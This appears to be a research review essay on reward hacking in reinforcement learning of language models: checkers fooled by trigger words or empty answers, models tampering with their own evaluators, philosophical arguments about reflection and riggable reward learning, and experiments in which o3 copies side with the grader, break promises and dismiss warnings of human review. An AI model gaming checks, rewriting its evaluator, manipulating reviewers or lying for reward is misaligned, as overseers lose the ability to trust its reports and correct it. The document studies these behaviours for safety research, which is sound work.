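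Triggers that work only some of the time do less harm. When "python" worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. When it worked half the time, neither model exploited it, and training went nearly as well as with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage. That explanation can't be right under Egashira and colleagues' definition of the term, which uses only true rewards and so does not depend on how often the trigger works.

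A simpler explanation is that a trigger that works half the time earns about 0.5 on average, while honest work on this task eventually earns about 0.9. Honest work earns only 0.2 at the start, so the model has to improve before it comes to rely on the trigger, and on a harder task it might not improve in time. Still, the result gives designers a reason to switch at random between checkers with different weaknesses, as long as one answer cannot contain the triggers for all of them.

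For a fault to affect training, the model must also be able to produce the output that triggers it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault triggered by that word had no effect on it. Size alone did not protect OLMo3-32B, which levelled off or collapsed with the same triggers as the smaller models.

Models can also get around false negatives in unexpected ways. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the task, though later than with a perfect checker.

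### Judges that accept empty answers

When no program can test a model's work, developers often use another language model to check it. Plesner and colleagues tried this on MBPP by having a model predict whether each test would pass. The best score in training was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90.0 with the real tests. These are single runs, and the two judges differ in several ways besides their error rates.

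Some judges have weaknesses much like the "python" trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which wrong answers consisted of a single symbol or a generic opening such as "Thought Process:". As judges, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these answers on average and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. When a model trained against a susceptible judge, 94% of its outputs came to contain only "Thought Process:".

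Chance affects whether a model discovers such a weakness. In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu, also reported by Gupta and Joshi, five of ten otherwise identical runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that became fixed within about 170 steps. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. A short test run that shows no exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

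The benefit of using several judges depends on how far their mistakes overlap. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the usual formula makes the average of *n* judges as reliable as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The panel that Gupta and Joshi cite, in which nine judges were worth about two votes, fits a ρ of about 0.44, and a hundred such judges would still count as only 2.3. Cleverer ways of combining the nine verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine truly independent judges.

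### Tampering with the evaluator

Gupta and Joshi's survey covers two experiments in which a model could change the program that evaluated it. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the first attempts at tampering failed and the model went back to ordinary solutions, but later attempts succeeded. An early decline in tampering therefore doesn't show that the problem has gone away. Tampering succeeded most readily when honest work seldom earned a reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering 99.9% of the time and solved only 1.2% of its programming problems.

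The experiment by Khalifa and colleagues shows how much a model's earlier training matters. Six models first learned from worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B and the other three tampered little or not at all. Of eight models trained without those examples, two learned to tamper, and their true reward stopped improving but did not collapse.

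Zhang cites a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become misaligned much more broadly. Zhang suggests that ordinary gaps in tests lack the feature that produces this effect, because the wrong programs that pass them look like honest attempts, but Zhang's experiment did not test that idea. Zhang also cites work by Beigi and colleagues (2026), which suggests that the problem can also be hard to see. Their model's rate of hacking fell to 3% under a correct reward, but the model kept the ability to hack.

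### How often training needed a trusted check

Egashira and colleagues tried alternating the flawed checker with a perfect one. For the faults that had made accuracy level off, using the perfect checker on one step in ten recovered most of the lost accuracy. For "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it took a perfect check on every second step. A designer facing that fault could therefore skip at most half of the perfect checks.

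Most of the models that recovered still used the trigger, but learned to include it in correct answers. The flawed checker then passed every answer, so only the training steps that used the perfect checker had any effect. The flawed checker's pass rate would be nearly 100% both for these models and for a model that had collapsed, so a designer cannot use its verdicts to judge whether the trusted checks are frequent enough.

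Repairing the checker can work too. Li, Wu and Liu retrained their judges on the outputs that had fooled them. This cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A fresh search then found new outputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time, and a more persistent learner might find them too.

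Other researchers changed what the model learned from. Khalifa and colleagues removed the inherited tampering by choosing worked examples by their true reward. Wu and Tang found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, and during training they gave less credit to answers that showed it strongly. Phi-4-mini's rate of tampering fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the same pattern only after training, as the model wrote its answers, left the rate at 72.3%. This suggests that preventing training from reinforcing tampering works better than blocking it later, although a model that still tampers in a quarter of its answers is far from safe.

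### How far the pattern extends

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. Egashira and colleagues provide the clearest support, because they changed the kind of error while keeping the task and the models the same. But the rate also matters, since the "python" trigger was ruinous when it always worked and nearly harmless when it worked half the time. In another study in the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

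The problem may be that designers usually measure the error rate too early. The rate at the start of the "python" runs did not predict trouble, because the model had not yet learned which wrong answers the checker would accept. By the end, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and that rate would have predicted the trouble. Designers who correct for error rates would therefore have to keep measuring them, and a change in the rate would often mean that the model had already begun to exploit the fault.

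The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, few used models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most used mathematics problems. Several of the main results come from a single run or a single pair of model and judge. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for long tasks in which an agent uses tools, where the agent has the most opportunity to interfere with its own evaluation.

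A better experiment would use coding agents from several families, including large ones, and three flawed checkers that initially accept the same share of wrong programs. One would make mistakes at random, one would always accept a fixed and varied set of wrong programs, and one would accept any program with a feature the agent can easily add. The researchers would measure true success with hidden tests on a machine the agent cannot reach, and continue training until accuracy stopped changing. They could then repeat the runs with trusted checks on 1%, 10% and 50% of the steps, and with an evaluator the agent can edit.

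If only the third checker caused a collapse, the pattern would extend well beyond small Qwen models. If all three gave similar results, the initial error rate would be a better guide than Gupta and Joshi think. The most worrying outcome would be if the larger agents also learned to exploit the second checker, because it is the most like ordinary test suites. Zhang's reassuring result would then hold only for models too weak to find the gaps.

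## Whether coherent beliefs remove the reason to tamper

Suppose the coding agent wants its work to be good and cares about passing the checker only because a pass is evidence of good work. If it rewrites the checker so that everything passes, it loses a useful test and gains nothing. Tampering is then a mistake by the agent's own standards, so nobody has to forbid it. The argument holds for this agent, but it depends on the agent's values as well as its beliefs.

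### What an agent can expect to believe later

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle of reflection concerns an agent's opinion of its own future credences. Write $P_0$ for its credences now and $P_1$ for its credences at some later time. Then for any proposition *A* and any number *r*,

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r$$

If the agent supposes that it will later be 80% confident of something, it should be 80% confident of it under that supposition. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) describes such an agent as treating its future self as an expert. The agent's present credence then equals the expected value of its future credence, as it did for the agent that conditions on the honest checker's verdict. This equality is often called conservation of expected evidence, and it means that the agent can't pick a test because it expects the result to be encouraging.

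Suppose half of the agent's work is good, and it must decide whether to merge a particular fix. Merging good work has a true reward of 1, merging bad work has a true reward of −1, and discarding the work is worth 0. Before deciding, the agent can run the honest checker or rewrite it to pass everything:

| | Honest checker | Rewritten checker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass | 55% | 100% |
| Credence in good work after a pass | 0.818 | 0.5 |
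| Credence in good work after a fail | 0.111 | (never fails) |
| Average later credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected true reward | 0.35 | 0 |
| Expected number of passes | 0.55 | 1 |

With the untampered checker, the agent merges after a pass and discards after a fail, which is worth 0.45 − 0.10, or 0.35. With the rewritten checker, the result gives it no evidence, and merging is worth 0.5 − 0.5, or 0. Tampering leaves the agent's average later credence unchanged but makes its decision worse.

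The agent must also understand what its tampering does. If it knew that the rewritten checker would always return a pass, but still planned to multiply its odds by 4.5 after each pass, it would expect its credence to rise from 0.5 to 0.818. That violates reflection, so a coherent agent would not make this mistake. But a coherent agent could still wrongly believe that its edit will remove the checker's errors. A perfect checker would be worth 0.5, since the agent would merge only the good half of its work, so it makes the edit and expects to gain 0.15. Its beliefs are coherent, but it ends up with a checker that passes everything. As with any agent that pursues a hidden true reward, the designer has to supply the right model of the feedback.

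Only the last row of the table matters to an agent that values passes for their own sake. Rewriting the checker raises the agent's expected reward from 0.55 to 1, and its beliefs can be coherent throughout. It expects a pass, receives one, and correctly remains 50% confident that the work is good.

### Future beliefs that deserve no trust

Reflection seems to go wrong for anyone who expects to think badly later. In an example by David Christensen that Briggs discusses, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you are about to take it, reflection requires you to be 99% confident now. Forgetting causes a similar problem. If you are eating spaghetti tonight, and you know that in a year you will remember only that you have spaghetti about one night in ten, reflection requires you to lower your present credence that you are eating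 spaghetti tonight to 10%, which you should not do. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens.

Briggs solves the problem by requiring reflection only of an agent that is certain it will condition on true evidence. Under some idealizing assumptions, this qualified principle follows from the laws of probability. An agent that is nearly certain it will condition properly should come close to obeying the original principle.

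The betting argument for unqualified reflection is much like the one for rigidity. A bookmaker who knows that you will take LSQ can sell you bets now and buy them back later at prices that guarantee you a loss. Briggs replies that this reveals "self-doubt", not incoherence. Your present beliefs are coherent, and they include the belief that your later beliefs will be wrong.

Briggs's account helps the argument against tampering. An agent that is 50% confident in its work might foresee that editing its own memory would make it 99% confident. If coherence required the agent to trust that future belief, the edit would look like a way to learn that the work was good. Briggs's account doesn't require this, so the agent can stay at 50% and regard the edit as damage.

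### When the agent's values depend on what it learns

Designers who don't know how to specify the true reward may build an agent that learns what to value while it acts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies such agents. Its main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and decides by asking one parent. The parent's answer becomes the child's reward function. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the banker's reward function yields 10 and the doctor's yields 1.

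Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". It can choose its own values by choosing whom to ask, and it will ask its mother. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. In an unriggable process, the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does, which is conservation of expected evidence applied to values.

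They also define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions merely help it discover those facts. If μ stands for a possible environment and *h* for everything the agent has done and seen, then

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

If the parents always agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks. But the child can still influence the result. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of whom to ask determines which career is right, so no prior fact settles the question.

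A riggable learner may knowingly choose something that is worse by every standard it could adopt. Suppose that asking the mother now costs 1 point under both reward functions:

| | Banker's reward function | Doctor's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But the child asks its mother, because it compares the banker's reward after asking her (9) with the doctor's reward after asking its father (1). Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

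They tested these ideas on a small grid where the agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step cost 0.1, and the father was closer than the mother. An agent that asked neither parent gave each reward function a weight of one half. They compared this ordinary learner with a "counterfactual" agent that pursued whatever the mother would have said if asked, and used her answer as the correct standard:

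| What the agent expects | What the ordinary learner does | Reward by its own standard | Reward by the correct standard | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
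| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", but it avoids asking so that it can keep giving half its weight to banking. A coherent agent that regarded the right career as a fact couldn't do this, because it would already believe whatever it knew the evidence would show.

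The third row is more troubling, because the learning process is unriggable and the agent still follows the wrong parent. Armstrong and colleagues give a worse example, in which a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins, but before the toss it can change the rule so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, it has an even chance of ending up wanting white to win, so reversing the rule doesn't change its expected reward function. It will still reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Conservation of expected evidence is therefore not enough to prevent manipulation.

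Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the "facts" in that larger set can be strange. In the independent-parents case, when both parents would say "banker", the true reward becomes 1.5 times the banker's function minus half the doctor's. The proof establishes that a fact exists, but not that it is the one the designers care about, as with the coin toss that could count as evidence of good work.

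The counterfactual agent avoids these problems because, as with the similar design described earlier, nothing it does can change what would have happened under a fixed policy. However, its designers must work out a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and the ability to correct an agent is often what designers most want to keep.

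### Trusting feedback only if it is legitimate

Demski (2025), in *Legitimate Deliberation*, tries to keep that ability without giving the agent a reason to seize control of its feedback. Demski first imagines an AI that obeys reflection completely, which means it trusts the beliefs of every later version of itself, including versions that people have retrained. If it can predict on Tuesday that its trainers will conclude on Wednesday that it should have shut down the day before, it shuts down on Tuesday. Acting on corrections before they arrive is very useful as long as the trainers stay in control.

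But the same AI might take control itself. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its reviewers would approve of it rewriting the checker. If it also takes over the review process, it can make their recorded approval certain and train itself on the result. Afterwards, it will be sure that the plan was right. Under complete reflection, it should therefore be sure now that the plan would be right if carried out. According to Demski, the problem is that "the AI thinks all feedback is legitimate".

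Demski proposes that the AI should trust a future belief only to the extent that the process behind it is legitimate. Legitimacy means whatever makes reasoning deserve trust, including logical validity, coherent probabilities, and social conditions such as a fair trial or a chance for people to object. Just as courts may refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed while drunk, the AI should give no weight to approval it obtained by manipulating its reviewers. In the example, its credence that the plan is right would stay at 0.1. Demski describes an "envelope of legitimacy", the range of situations in which the AI would keep receiving legitimate feedback. When the AI considers a plan that would take it outside the envelope, it should not believe the conclusions it would reach there.

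Briggs makes a similar exception for future beliefs that don't come from conditioning on true evidence, but this test is too narrow for Demski's purpose. Retraining a neural network is not conditioning, and a good correction might change how the AI reasons or what it values, so legitimacy has to cover those changes too. Demski suspects that legitimacy is as complex as human values and that an AI would have to keep learning about it from people.

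That makes the proposal partly circular. If the trainers forget to teach the AI that flattery is a form of manipulation, the AI may accept approval that it won by flattery, including approval of the idea that flattery is harmless. Demski hopes for a "basin of attraction", in which an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy helps people improve it, so that errors shrink over time. But Demski admits that ruling out many forms of manipulation while missing a few could easily be catastrophic. Demski also admits that the argument needs a measure of how close to correct the AI's initial idea must be, and no such measure exists yet.

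One commenter on Demski's post doubts that there is a single basin. People have conflicting ideas of what makes a process legitimate, and these could lead to different conclusions even if nobody cheats. The commenter would proceed by steps that seem legitimate at the time, without demanding a guarantee. An AI that is too suspicious could also dismiss an unwelcome but genuine correction. Demski wants the AI to resist modification only when it sees real signs of illegitimacy, but it would have to judge which signs are real.

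Selective trust may be a good solution for an agent that wants to find out what is right, but an agent that only wants approval can recognize that the approval is illegitimate and take it anyway.

### Whether trained models pursue reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner challenged the assumption that training produces agents that want reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If training rewards an agent for eating pizza, the agent may come to want pizza rather than reward, because the reward strengthens whatever computation led to the eating, and that computation need not involve thinking about reward. Turner limits the claim to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with an explicit model of the world. GRPO is one of these methods.

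By 2025, developers had often caught language models cheating, for example by writing the expected test outputs into a program. Turner replied that these models were finding unintended solutions to the task, which doesn't show that they wanted the score. Anthropic had tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. However, Turner came to consider reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022, partly because language models understand reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have.

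The best evidence that this happens comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). When the grader (the process that scores the model) rewards helpful behaviour, a model that seeks a high score behaves the same as one that tries to help its user. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The first copy's documents describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy adopts the style that it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader over the user. The documents give users the opposite preference to the grader because a helpful model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

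They applied this method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew on average as training continued, while preferences between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. These are the shares that broke the promise:

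| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later model's honesty depended far more on what it thought would earn reward. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports. Models that had learned to cheat on tests also became more sensitive to the grader. In experiments on one coding style choice, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

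These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves only task-specific habits. A habit of writing single quotation marks would not reverse when the model's beliefs about the grader did. But the results don't quite show that the model meets Turner's definition. In the promise experiment, the grader that led to 87% dishonesty rewarded finishing the task, so the model never had to choose between the task and the reward. It also had no opportunity to alter the grader.

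*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) comes closer to Turner's test. Its prompts contain a simple instruction and a stray piece of text suggesting that the grader rewards the opposite. The late o3 copy followed this hint more often than the early one, sometimes even when the prompt described doing so as misaligned. It did not follow the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out. When the prompt warned that humans would review its reasoning, it sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff. The released version of o3 followed the hints less, and commenters on the post disagreed about how much safety training had removed the tendency rather than hidden it.

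Neither experiment shows why the model follows the grader. It may value reward for its own sake, or seek reward to avoid modification and protect some other goal. A commenter on the toy experiment argued that a model with a secret long-term goal would not reveal itself so easily. The reply was that the model might correctly expect no serious consequences, and that for now "we can't tell what it is". Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish the two motives either, and they treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting and not in another.

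The argument from coherence applies only to an agent that values the true reward. If Turner is right about a model, its behaviour depends on which habits training has strengthened, so it may tamper out of habit without comparing the value of honest and rigged checks. If the model instead seeks the reward signal itself, it may compare them correctly and prefer the rigged check.

### Experiments on motive

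Researchers could test the argument by letting a model choose between the two checkers in the first table, an honest one and one that passes everything, before it decides whether to merge its work. They could first use invented documents to convince one copy of the model that the grader counts passes and another that the grader counts only working software. If both copies chose the honest checker, the model would value good work enough for the argument to apply. If the first copy chose the rigged checker and could still say accurately that the checker's passes meant nothing, better beliefs would not have solved the problem. Turner's prediction would fail if ordinary training produced a model that reliably interfered with its reward signal at the expense of the task. Turner has suggested that "reliably" should mean in more than 70% of choices across varied tasks.

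Researchers could separate the two motives for seeking reward by convincing a model that a score will be recorded but will never affect its training or release. A model that values the score itself should still pursue it, while one that seeks reward to protect another goal should stop. This test is harder to interpret because the late o3 copy reasoned at such length about what its testers wanted that almost any choice could have several explanations.

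Testing Demski's hope for a basin of attraction would take a longer experiment. Researchers could train a model to reject several kinds of manipulated feedback, leave out one kind, and let the model help choose the feedback for each later round of training. If the model got better at rejecting the omitted kind over many rounds, that would support the idea that a model with a roughly correct notion of legitimacy can improve it. If the model accepted more of the omitted kind, the circularity would be a practical problem, and designers would need a protected source of feedback that the model had no part in choosing.
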